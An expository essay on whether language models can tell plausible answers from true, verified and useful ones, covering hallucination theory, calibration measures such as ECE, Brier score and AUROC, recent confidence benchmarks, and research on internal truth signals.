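# Whether language models can tell plausible information from verified and useful information

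## Plausible, true, verified and useful answers

A language model is a computer program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people type questions to a language model and read its replies. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some of their questions have consequences the same day, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, whether a benefit has changed, or how much water to carry up a mountain.

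A language model's replies read well whether or not they are right. A clear, specific statement from a pharmacist or a railway clerk is usually based on some checking, but one from a language model may not be, because of how the model works.

### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the distribution in the standard form, p(next token | tokens so far, θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The model's answer is a continuation of the text that begins with the user's question. After "The pharmacy is", the token "open" might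 have a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.2 (invented figures), so the user could read either.

Training sets the parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to make the text people wrote more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Because the only objective is to match the text, a false sentence has the same weight as a true one that occurs equally often.

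The second stage, post-training, turns a model that continues text into an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described an early version when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI fitted a "reward model" to those rankings and used a learning algorithm to push the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. A ranking records which reply a trainer preferred, so it favours truth only as far as the trainer can recognise it. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and said one reason was that this training had "no source of truth".

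Developers have since added stricter feedback by directly rewarding correct results in mathematics and computer code, where a program can test them. Current models also write out their working at length, in a "chain of thought", before they reply, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training through which such models learn to "recognize their mistakes". An independent study, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. These gains should matter most where the working shows the mistake, as when one step does not follow from the step before. The working may not show that an opening time is wrong, because nothing else in the text contradicts it.

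Researchers can also ask a model whether its own answer is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a method in which a model chooses an answer, the same model is prompted to judge that answer true or false, and the probability of "True" serves as a confidence score. The score may well be informative, but it comes from the same parameters that produced the answer, without any outside source. Plain text generation also has no step that compares the finished sentence with the world.

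A language model can use an outside source only if developers connect it to one. In retrieval, the system fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* states that search tools are on by default for all its models, and that replies without search rely on what the model learned in training, which stops at a cutoff date. Retrieval changes the text the model works from, but the model still writes its answer one token at a time, and the system may fetch the wrong page.

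### Why good training data do not prevent errors

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply had the form of a correct answer, but the date hardly appears in the training text, so the model could learn little about it there beyond that form.

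Their paper turns this into a theorem. Take all plausible strings of text and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Now consider a yes/no task: given a string, is it valid? Half the test strings come from true training text and half are random picks from E. A language model can perform this task if one counts a string as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

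error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the yes/no task) − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays the second term is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The third term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. When both terms are negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test strings must produce errors in at least 20% of what it generates. Intuitively, writing a valid statement is harder than recognising one, because the writer implicitly has to judge whether each candidate is valid.

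The proof assumes error-free training text, so real text should give worse results. For arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from any pattern, the bound implies that a pretrained model should err at least about as often as the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in many places. They are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary, and the holiday hours of a local pharmacy are probably closer to that case.

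The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) attributes more of the problem to generating text one token at a time. If an early token is wrong, later tokens build on it without correction, and one mistake snowballs into several. Kalai and colleagues consider this secondary, since human speakers also produce one word at a time and the bound holds for any method of fitting a model to a distribution of text. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, because the theorem explains why a model was likely to get a date wrong, and snowballing explains how that error spreads through the rest of the paragraph.

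Errors are not inevitable in a finished product. The theorem covers models straight out of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of fixed questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be nearly useless as an assistant. Actual systems fall between these two extremes, and they have improved. The press release for the International AI Safety Report, published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says hallucinations have "become less common". The report itself, based on evidence from before December 2025, still lists producing text free of false statements "with very high reliability" among the things most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do.

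### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" is a loose metaphor, since nothing in the software resembles a false perception, and researchers have used it for different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then extended it to any passage that the original document does not support, even if the passage is correct. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards "false about the world".

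The same answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses and correct in the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination by the standard of summarisation, because it contradicts the source, but it is correct by the standard of general question answering.

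Their remedy is for every test of hallucination to state its reference, meaning the facts that settle what is true for the task, and a rule for which source to follow when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a wider definition that covers any output "not fully grounded or verifiable". OpenAI's help page uses the word in its everyday sense, and its examples include inaccurate dates and invented quotations.

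A working definition that covers both traditions is that a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Because an unsupported statement can be true, a correct answer may still be a hallucination under this definition, but not under the one from Liu and colleagues. The disagreement arises because people use the same word for several properties of an answer.

### One sentence, four situations

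Suppose it is a public holiday, and a father with a prescription for his daughter's ear infection asks a chatbot whether the pharmacy on Mill Street is open. The chatbot replies, "Yes, it is open today from 10 am to 4 pm."

The reply is plausible if it seems likely to be true, whether or not it is. It is true if the pharmacy opens at ten and closes at four that day. It is verified if someone or something has checked it against a source that could have shown it to be false. It is useful if the father makes a better decision after reading it than he would have made otherwise.

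The sentence is plausible however it came about, because pharmacies often keep short hours on holidays. A true answer can also be implausible. If the pharmacy opened only from 7.10 to 7.50 that morning, a correct reply would look like a mistake.

Suppose first that the chatbot ran no search. The model gave hours that are common for pharmacies on holidays, and the one on Mill Street happens to keep them. The father drives over and collects the antibiotic. The reply was plausible, true and useful, though nobody had checked it. The method's unreliability shows only over many questions. If it gives the same reply about ten pharmacies and four of them are shut, four people waste a journey, and none of them could have told from the reply that their pharmacy was shut.

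Real chatbots behave similarly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Many answers were accurate. But when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. A person who asked one of these models only once and got the correct year had no way of knowing that it gave the wrong year on other days.

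Now suppose that the chatbot did search, and found holiday hours of 10 to 4 on a page from last year on the pharmacy's website. The father arrives to find the pharmacy closed this year. The reply may have included a link, which made it look checked. But it was not verified, because last year's page would be the same whether or not the pharmacy opens this year, so it could not have shown the claim to be false. The page is still some evidence, since a shop that opened last year is more likely to open again, but that is weaker than a test the claim could have failed.

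A page for the current year would have supplied that test, but it could still have misled him if the pharmacist had posted the hours on Friday and fallen ill on Sunday. Verification makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. It can also check the wrong part of a claim. On 4 August, Full Fact asked Gemini for the number of small-boat arrivals in Britain in the first half of 2026, and Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that this was a running total of 14,526 up to 1 August minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. Anyone who checked the subtraction would have found it correct, but the answer was wrong because it still included arrivals on 1 August.

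In another version, the chatbot reads this year's page and the pharmacy is open as stated, but the antibiotic is out of stock. The reply is plausible, true and verified, yet the father comes home without the medicine. He asked about opening hours, but he was deciding where to get the antibiotic, and that depended on which pharmacy had it in stock, which he never mentioned. The reply would still get full marks on a test that checked it against the pharmacy's actual hours. Measuring usefulness has to start from the person, which makes it much harder than measuring accuracy.

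In the final case, the page is current, the pharmacy is open and the antibiotic is in stock. The father walks to Mill Street instead of driving forty minutes to a hospital dispensary, as he would have done without the reply. The reply is now plausible, true, verified and useful, though its wording is the same as before.

The words do not separate these situations, but the model may contain information about whether its training or sources support an answer or the answer merely sounds right. When it guesses, the probabilities of "open" and "closed" may be close together, and when it has a current page in its input, they may be further apart. That information would help the father only if the wording of the reply conveyed it. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that correct and outdated answers came in the same confident tone.

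The last question is whether the father decides better with the reply than without it. Single cases rarely settle that. In September 2026 Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reported on three hikers whom rescuers had to bring down from Mount Shasta in California. The county sheriff claimed that Gemini had advised them to carry far less food and water than the climb needs. It is unclear how much the chatbot and the hikers each contributed to the outcome, and nobody knows what the hikers would have packed without Gemini's advice.

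## Calibration and the confidence models state

Suppose the father in the pharmacy example had asked the chatbot how sure it was, and it had replied "90%". That figure is the model's stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives when asked. The model generates the figure the same way it generated the opening hours, so the 90% may have no better basis than they do. A single answer cannot show whether 90% was accurate, because the pharmacy could be open or closed without contradicting a 90% forecast. Researchers therefore collect hundreds of answers, each with a stated confidence, and count how many are right.

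Researchers assess a model's stated confidence by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

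### Measuring the two properties

Three invented models show how the measures work. Each answers ten questions and gets six right. Model A states 90% confidence on five answers and 60% on the other five, and gets three right in each group. Model B states 60% on every answer. Model C states 90% on five answers, all of which are right, and 60% on the other five, one of which is right.

A reliability diagram plots such results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. Model B has a single point, on the diagonal. Model A has one point on the diagonal and one well below it, because only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Model C's point at 90% confidence is slightly above the diagonal, and its point at 60% is far below it.

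The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the points and the diagonal. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and add up over the bins

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers in total, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. For model A this gives 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15. Model B scores 0 and model C scores 0.25.

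The choice of bins affects ECE. If a single bin held all ten answers, model C's ECE would drop from 0.25 to 0.15, because its underconfidence at 90% would partly cancel its overconfidence at 60%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) points out that the edges of the bins also matter, since many models give round figures that fall exactly on an edge.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between each stated confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

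Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence adds 0.81. The expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, and it gets worse as the stated confidence moves above or below that. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score for stating p is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.6.

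AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Model C has 6 right and 4 wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Models A and B both score 0.5, A because its wins and losses cancel and B because every pair is a tie.

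| Model | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| B | none given | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| C | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.92 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. Model C is the most helpful of the three, even though it has the worst ECE. Someone with time to check five answers could check the five that model C gave with 60% confidence and catch all four of its mistakes, whereas checking five of model B's answers at random would catch two on average. Model C's figures are also easy to correct. Anyone with a long enough record of its answers could read 90% as 100% and 60% as 20%, which would bring the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.08. The same correction would only turn model A into model B.

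Model C's advantage shrinks for someone who asks one question and takes the stated confidence at face value. That person would read 60% as better than even odds, though such answers are right only one time in five. Calibration therefore matters most to someone like the father, while discrimination matters most to someone with many answers to sort. Real systems can resemble model C. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.811) despite poor calibration (ECE 0.331).

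### Early comparisons with people

Psychologists had measured both properties in people for decades before chatbots existed, and had generally found people overconfident. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) compared people and free chatbots on the same tasks in five studies between late 2023 and early 2025. The tasks included predicting American football results and Oscar winners, recognising quick sketches and answering trivia. In three of the five studies, participants estimated their total score before and after the task.

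The best-known result comes from the sketches. People predicted that they would recognise 13.1 of 20 on average, recognised 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.2 and recognised 12.5, about as many as people did, but afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10, recognised fewer than one, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the research, reported that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task, but the paper's results are more mixed. On 22 trivia questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted it would get 14.1 right on average and got 16.2, so it was underconfident. Its estimate after the task was 15.1, which was more accurate than its prediction. The people in that study did not get any better at estimating their scores.

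The pattern was different again for discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, so their confidence in an answer carried no information about whether it was right, while Sonnet's was 0.65. On the sketches, Gemini's AUROC was 0.74, close to people's 0.79, even though it greatly overestimated how many it had got right. Gemini's figure is based on only about 28 right answers out of 600, but it is another hint that a model can rank its answers sensibly even when its stated confidence is far too high. Developers have since replaced all of these chatbots, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

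### ConfidenceBench and its baseline

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, written by hand and kept private so that no model could have been trained on them. The researchers asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question three times, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5 as separate models. They requested an answer and a confidence rating in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and explained in the prompt that 50 meant a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

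A quarter of the questions tested reasoning about physical objects, a quarter required precise arithmetic, and a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known book. The last quarter were "unknowable" without direct access to the fact, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The main finding was that five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than a "calibrated-random" baseline, which guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. The baseline's expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

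This is less damning than it sounds. A model that always states its own accuracy, a, has an expected Brier score of a × (1 − a), which is highest when a is one half. Model B above is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, so it would also lose to the blind guesser. The guesser does well because each of its answers is probably wrong, so it can state low confidence every time. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would have earned by always stating its overall accuracy. The last column below gives that score, calculated from the published accuracies.

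| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

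The bottom five rows show the models that did worse than the guesser. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still did better than a constant confidence figure would have, and two more roughly matched it. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its confidence figures were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was barely higher when its stated confidence was higher. It was one of Google's more recent models in the test, so newer models were not always better calibrated.

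ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated model because its unrounded Brier score was slightly lower than Gemini's. GPT-5 at its standard setting had the best ECE, at 0.067 against 0.069 for Opus. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored an impressive 0.105 on Brier and 0.053 on ECE, but one person's scores are little evidence about people in general.

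The kiosk questions are the closest in the test to the question about the pharmacy's holiday hours. The stronger models sensibly stated 25% confidence on most of them and, if anything, were right more often than that. But the kiosk questions look unanswerable to any reader, and the prompt gave the figure for a blind guess. A question about opening hours looks ordinary, so models may be less cautious when answering it.

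### Hard questions, easy questions

Whether a model is overconfident depends heavily on how hard the test is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests, which were easy for them, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, where they got 59% right.

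These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that changes the difficulty and little else. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess k and a margin of r years, the true probability is

Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

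where S_i is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Both come from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. LifeEval can therefore compare each stated confidence with an exact probability, where most tests have only a right or wrong outcome.

In LifeEval, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. From the hardest LifeEval questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by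 82 percentage points and confidence rose by only 46. That difference is enough to produce both errors, even without any motive to appear knowledgeable.

The average also hides a large difference between models. The five that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models, which write out their working, guessed only slightly better than the six chat models (54.2% against 52.8%, where the best possible score was 56.8%). But they were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 and a correlation between confidence and true probability of 0.94 against 0.48. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, as happens when a model states much the same confidence for every question. Writing out the working probably helps a good deal on this task because a model can estimate the odds from what it has learned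 about life expectancy.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that every model was overconfident on average on three sets of medical questions, with GPT-6 Sol overconfident by 8 to 16 percentage points.

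Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped eight problems that had already been solved and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. A proof-checking program confirmed the formal versions of these proofs, a few of which assume some geometric facts without proof.

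| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% on every problem. Khaitan and colleagues note that the high forecasts were often for problems where the model had found a plausible first reduction but never turned it into a full proof.

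The design accounts for part of that gap. The model had to produce 100 problems with estimated chances of at least 50%, so even if it had forecast exactly 50% for every problem, it would have been about 40 points too high. Choosing the problems with the highest estimated chances also tends to select those the model overestimated. A 50-point gap is therefore unlikely on everyday questions.

The forecasts were still some guide to which problems were worth trying. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more and five of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. That figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes (the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.10), and some of them came in groups of linked problems solved by one argument. The result is reasonable evidence that the forecasts ranked problems better than chance, but weak evidence of how much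 better.

### Does the result depend on how one asks?

All these figures might have been different if the models had been asked in another way. One factor is who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer, word for word, appeared sometimes in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, and sometimes in the user's part.

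The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on whether the researchers asked for a true/false judgement, a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points. The bias appears even when the model did not choose the answer. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's part of the conversation in turn, so three out of four were wrong. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

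Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, which is to give the model its own answer as if the user had proposed it. The father could open a new chat, say he has heard the pharmacy is open from 10 to 4, and ask how likely that is. In the experiments, this reduced overconfidence on exam questions, mathematics and common misconceptions, but the effect may differ for local facts.

The same paper identifies post-training as a deeper cause. It measured calibration from the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters A to D. Before post-training, the average ECE of the six models was about 0.06, consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining pushes miscalibration towards zero. After post-training, and in the usual chat format, it was about 0.22. The models' probabilities became a worse guide to whether their answers were right, even though accuracy rose by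 about five points over the same steps.

The scale on which models state their confidence also affects how informative it is. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that when models were asked for a figure from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. So a reply of "95%" may be closer to a default than to an estimate. A scale from 0 to 20 made confidence slightly more informative for every model. On a measure where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini's from 0.74 to 0.79, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale.

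Small changes to a prompt's wording usually have little effect on the confidence a model states. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's confidence scores were nearly the same across four paraphrases of a prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that scores moved more when researchers changed the request for confidence, for instance by asking for "certainty" instead of "probability" or by using a different scale. A measure of stability was 0.913 for these changes and 0.986 for other changes to the prompt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested a bigger change, which was to ask for the confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made the scores respond more to difficulty.

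The objection most weakens comparisons between different kinds of confidence score. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, or they can measure the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, and published studies disagree about which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept the answers, the stated confidence and the marking fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which score looked better calibrated. A study's finding that one kind of score is better calibrated may therefore reflect its choice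 of prompt.

Results for stated confidence alone are more reliable, with some qualifications. ECE depends on the model, the questions and the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE was 0.086 in ConfidenceBench, where the prompt explained what 25 and 50 meant, and 0.15 in Dai and Wang's tests, where the prompt explained only the two ends of the scale. The questions also differed, so these results cannot show how much of the gap came from the prompt. The hard-easy effect is better supported. LifeEval asked for confidence in the same way at every margin of error, so a change of wording cannot have created the difference between hard and easy questions, though a better way of asking might shrink the effect.

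Kim and Kang also came close to testing whether a model can tell a true answer from a plausible one. They supplied the answers and had the models state only a probability. When the supplied answer was the correct answer to a different question, and so usually absurd, average confidence was 18%. But confidence was only 5.6 percentage points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models gave both answers the same probability in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%. Writing a correct answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 11 points, about twice the difference between correct and plausible wrong answers.

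In the models Kim and Kang tested, stated confidence seems to track how plausible an answer sounds much more closely than whether it is true. These models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. The results also leave open whether the models have a better internal signal than the confidence they state.

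## What models register internally about their own knowledge

Kim and Kang's results suit a sceptic, who could say that stated confidence barely separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones because the model contains nothing better to report. The sceptic can also point to the way developers train models:

1. Training rewards a model for producing likely text.
2. Likely text includes falsehoods.
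3. A model does not learn what training does not reward.
4. So a model cannot tell true statements from plausible ones.

The first premise describes pretraining accurately. It describes post-training less well, since developers now also reward correct results in mathematics and code. But no program can check a pharmacy's holiday hours that way, so the premise is accurate enough for the father's question. The second premise is also true, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

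The third premise is weaker than it looks because "reward" is ambiguous. If it means only what developers set out to reward, the premise is false. Nobody rewards a model for grammar as such, but models learn grammar because it makes the next word easier to predict. If "reward" includes anything that improves prediction, the premise is plausible. But then the sceptic has to show that telling true from false does not improve prediction, and there are some reasons to think it does.

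### How training on text could produce a truth signal

People who write one false statement often write more of them, so a model that has registered the first as false can better predict the rest of the page. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training a very small network on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones internally, and its predictions improved as it did so. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models were consistent with this account.

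The mechanism depends on errors occurring together. If an otherwise accurate directory gives the wrong hours for one pharmacy, a model can't detect the mistake from the surrounding text.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a different reason, which concerns the model's own answers. They draw many answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretraining never mentions this quantity, but it still affects the training score. That score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, so lower is better. Suppose that on some large set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, in whatever wording, and the answer is right only 60% of the time. With all other answers lumped together, the average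 score is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the score to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its score. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and have only partial proofs that it does.

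To make the adjustment, a model must represent how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word, but that representation need not contain the right answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a pretrained model answers in a word or a sentence. It does not predict good calibration when the model first writes out a chain of thought, because the model may not be able to predict which answer its reasoning will reach, or after post-training, which trains the model for other goals. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only the pretrained models giving short answers were reliably well calibrated.

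These results are enough to reject the third premise as a general rule, since nobody rewarded the models for calibration over meanings. They are less helpful to someone using a chatbot, because chatbots have been through post-training. They also concern only the share of answers that are right. A model that is 60% confident in each of its answers to a set of questions can be right on 60% of them, as calibration requires, without giving any sign of which ones.

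### P(True) and P(IK)

Early evidence that models contain such a sign came from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them before post-training. Its first measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked to judge whether a proposed answer is true.

P(True) worked poorly when the model judged its own answer without any examples, with most values near 50%. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration. On questions with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them, perhaps because a model that has produced "James Monroe" once and "Thomas Jefferson" twice can compare them. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more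 often than the model's answers overall.

Kadavath and colleagues' second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, regardless of any particular answer. To estimate it, they added a small extra output to the model. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained the extended model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They then tested it on other kinds of task. The figures below are AUROC.

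| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over to every other task, but often weakly. Its predictions on new tasks were often poorly calibrated, usually because they were too low. P(IK) also rose when Kadavath and colleagues put a relevant document before the question, as it should if it reflects the chance of answering correctly.

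It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small. A measure of general difficulty would still help the father somewhat, because it would mark a local pharmacy's holiday hours as something models rarely get right, but he could not use it to learn whether this model had read the right page.

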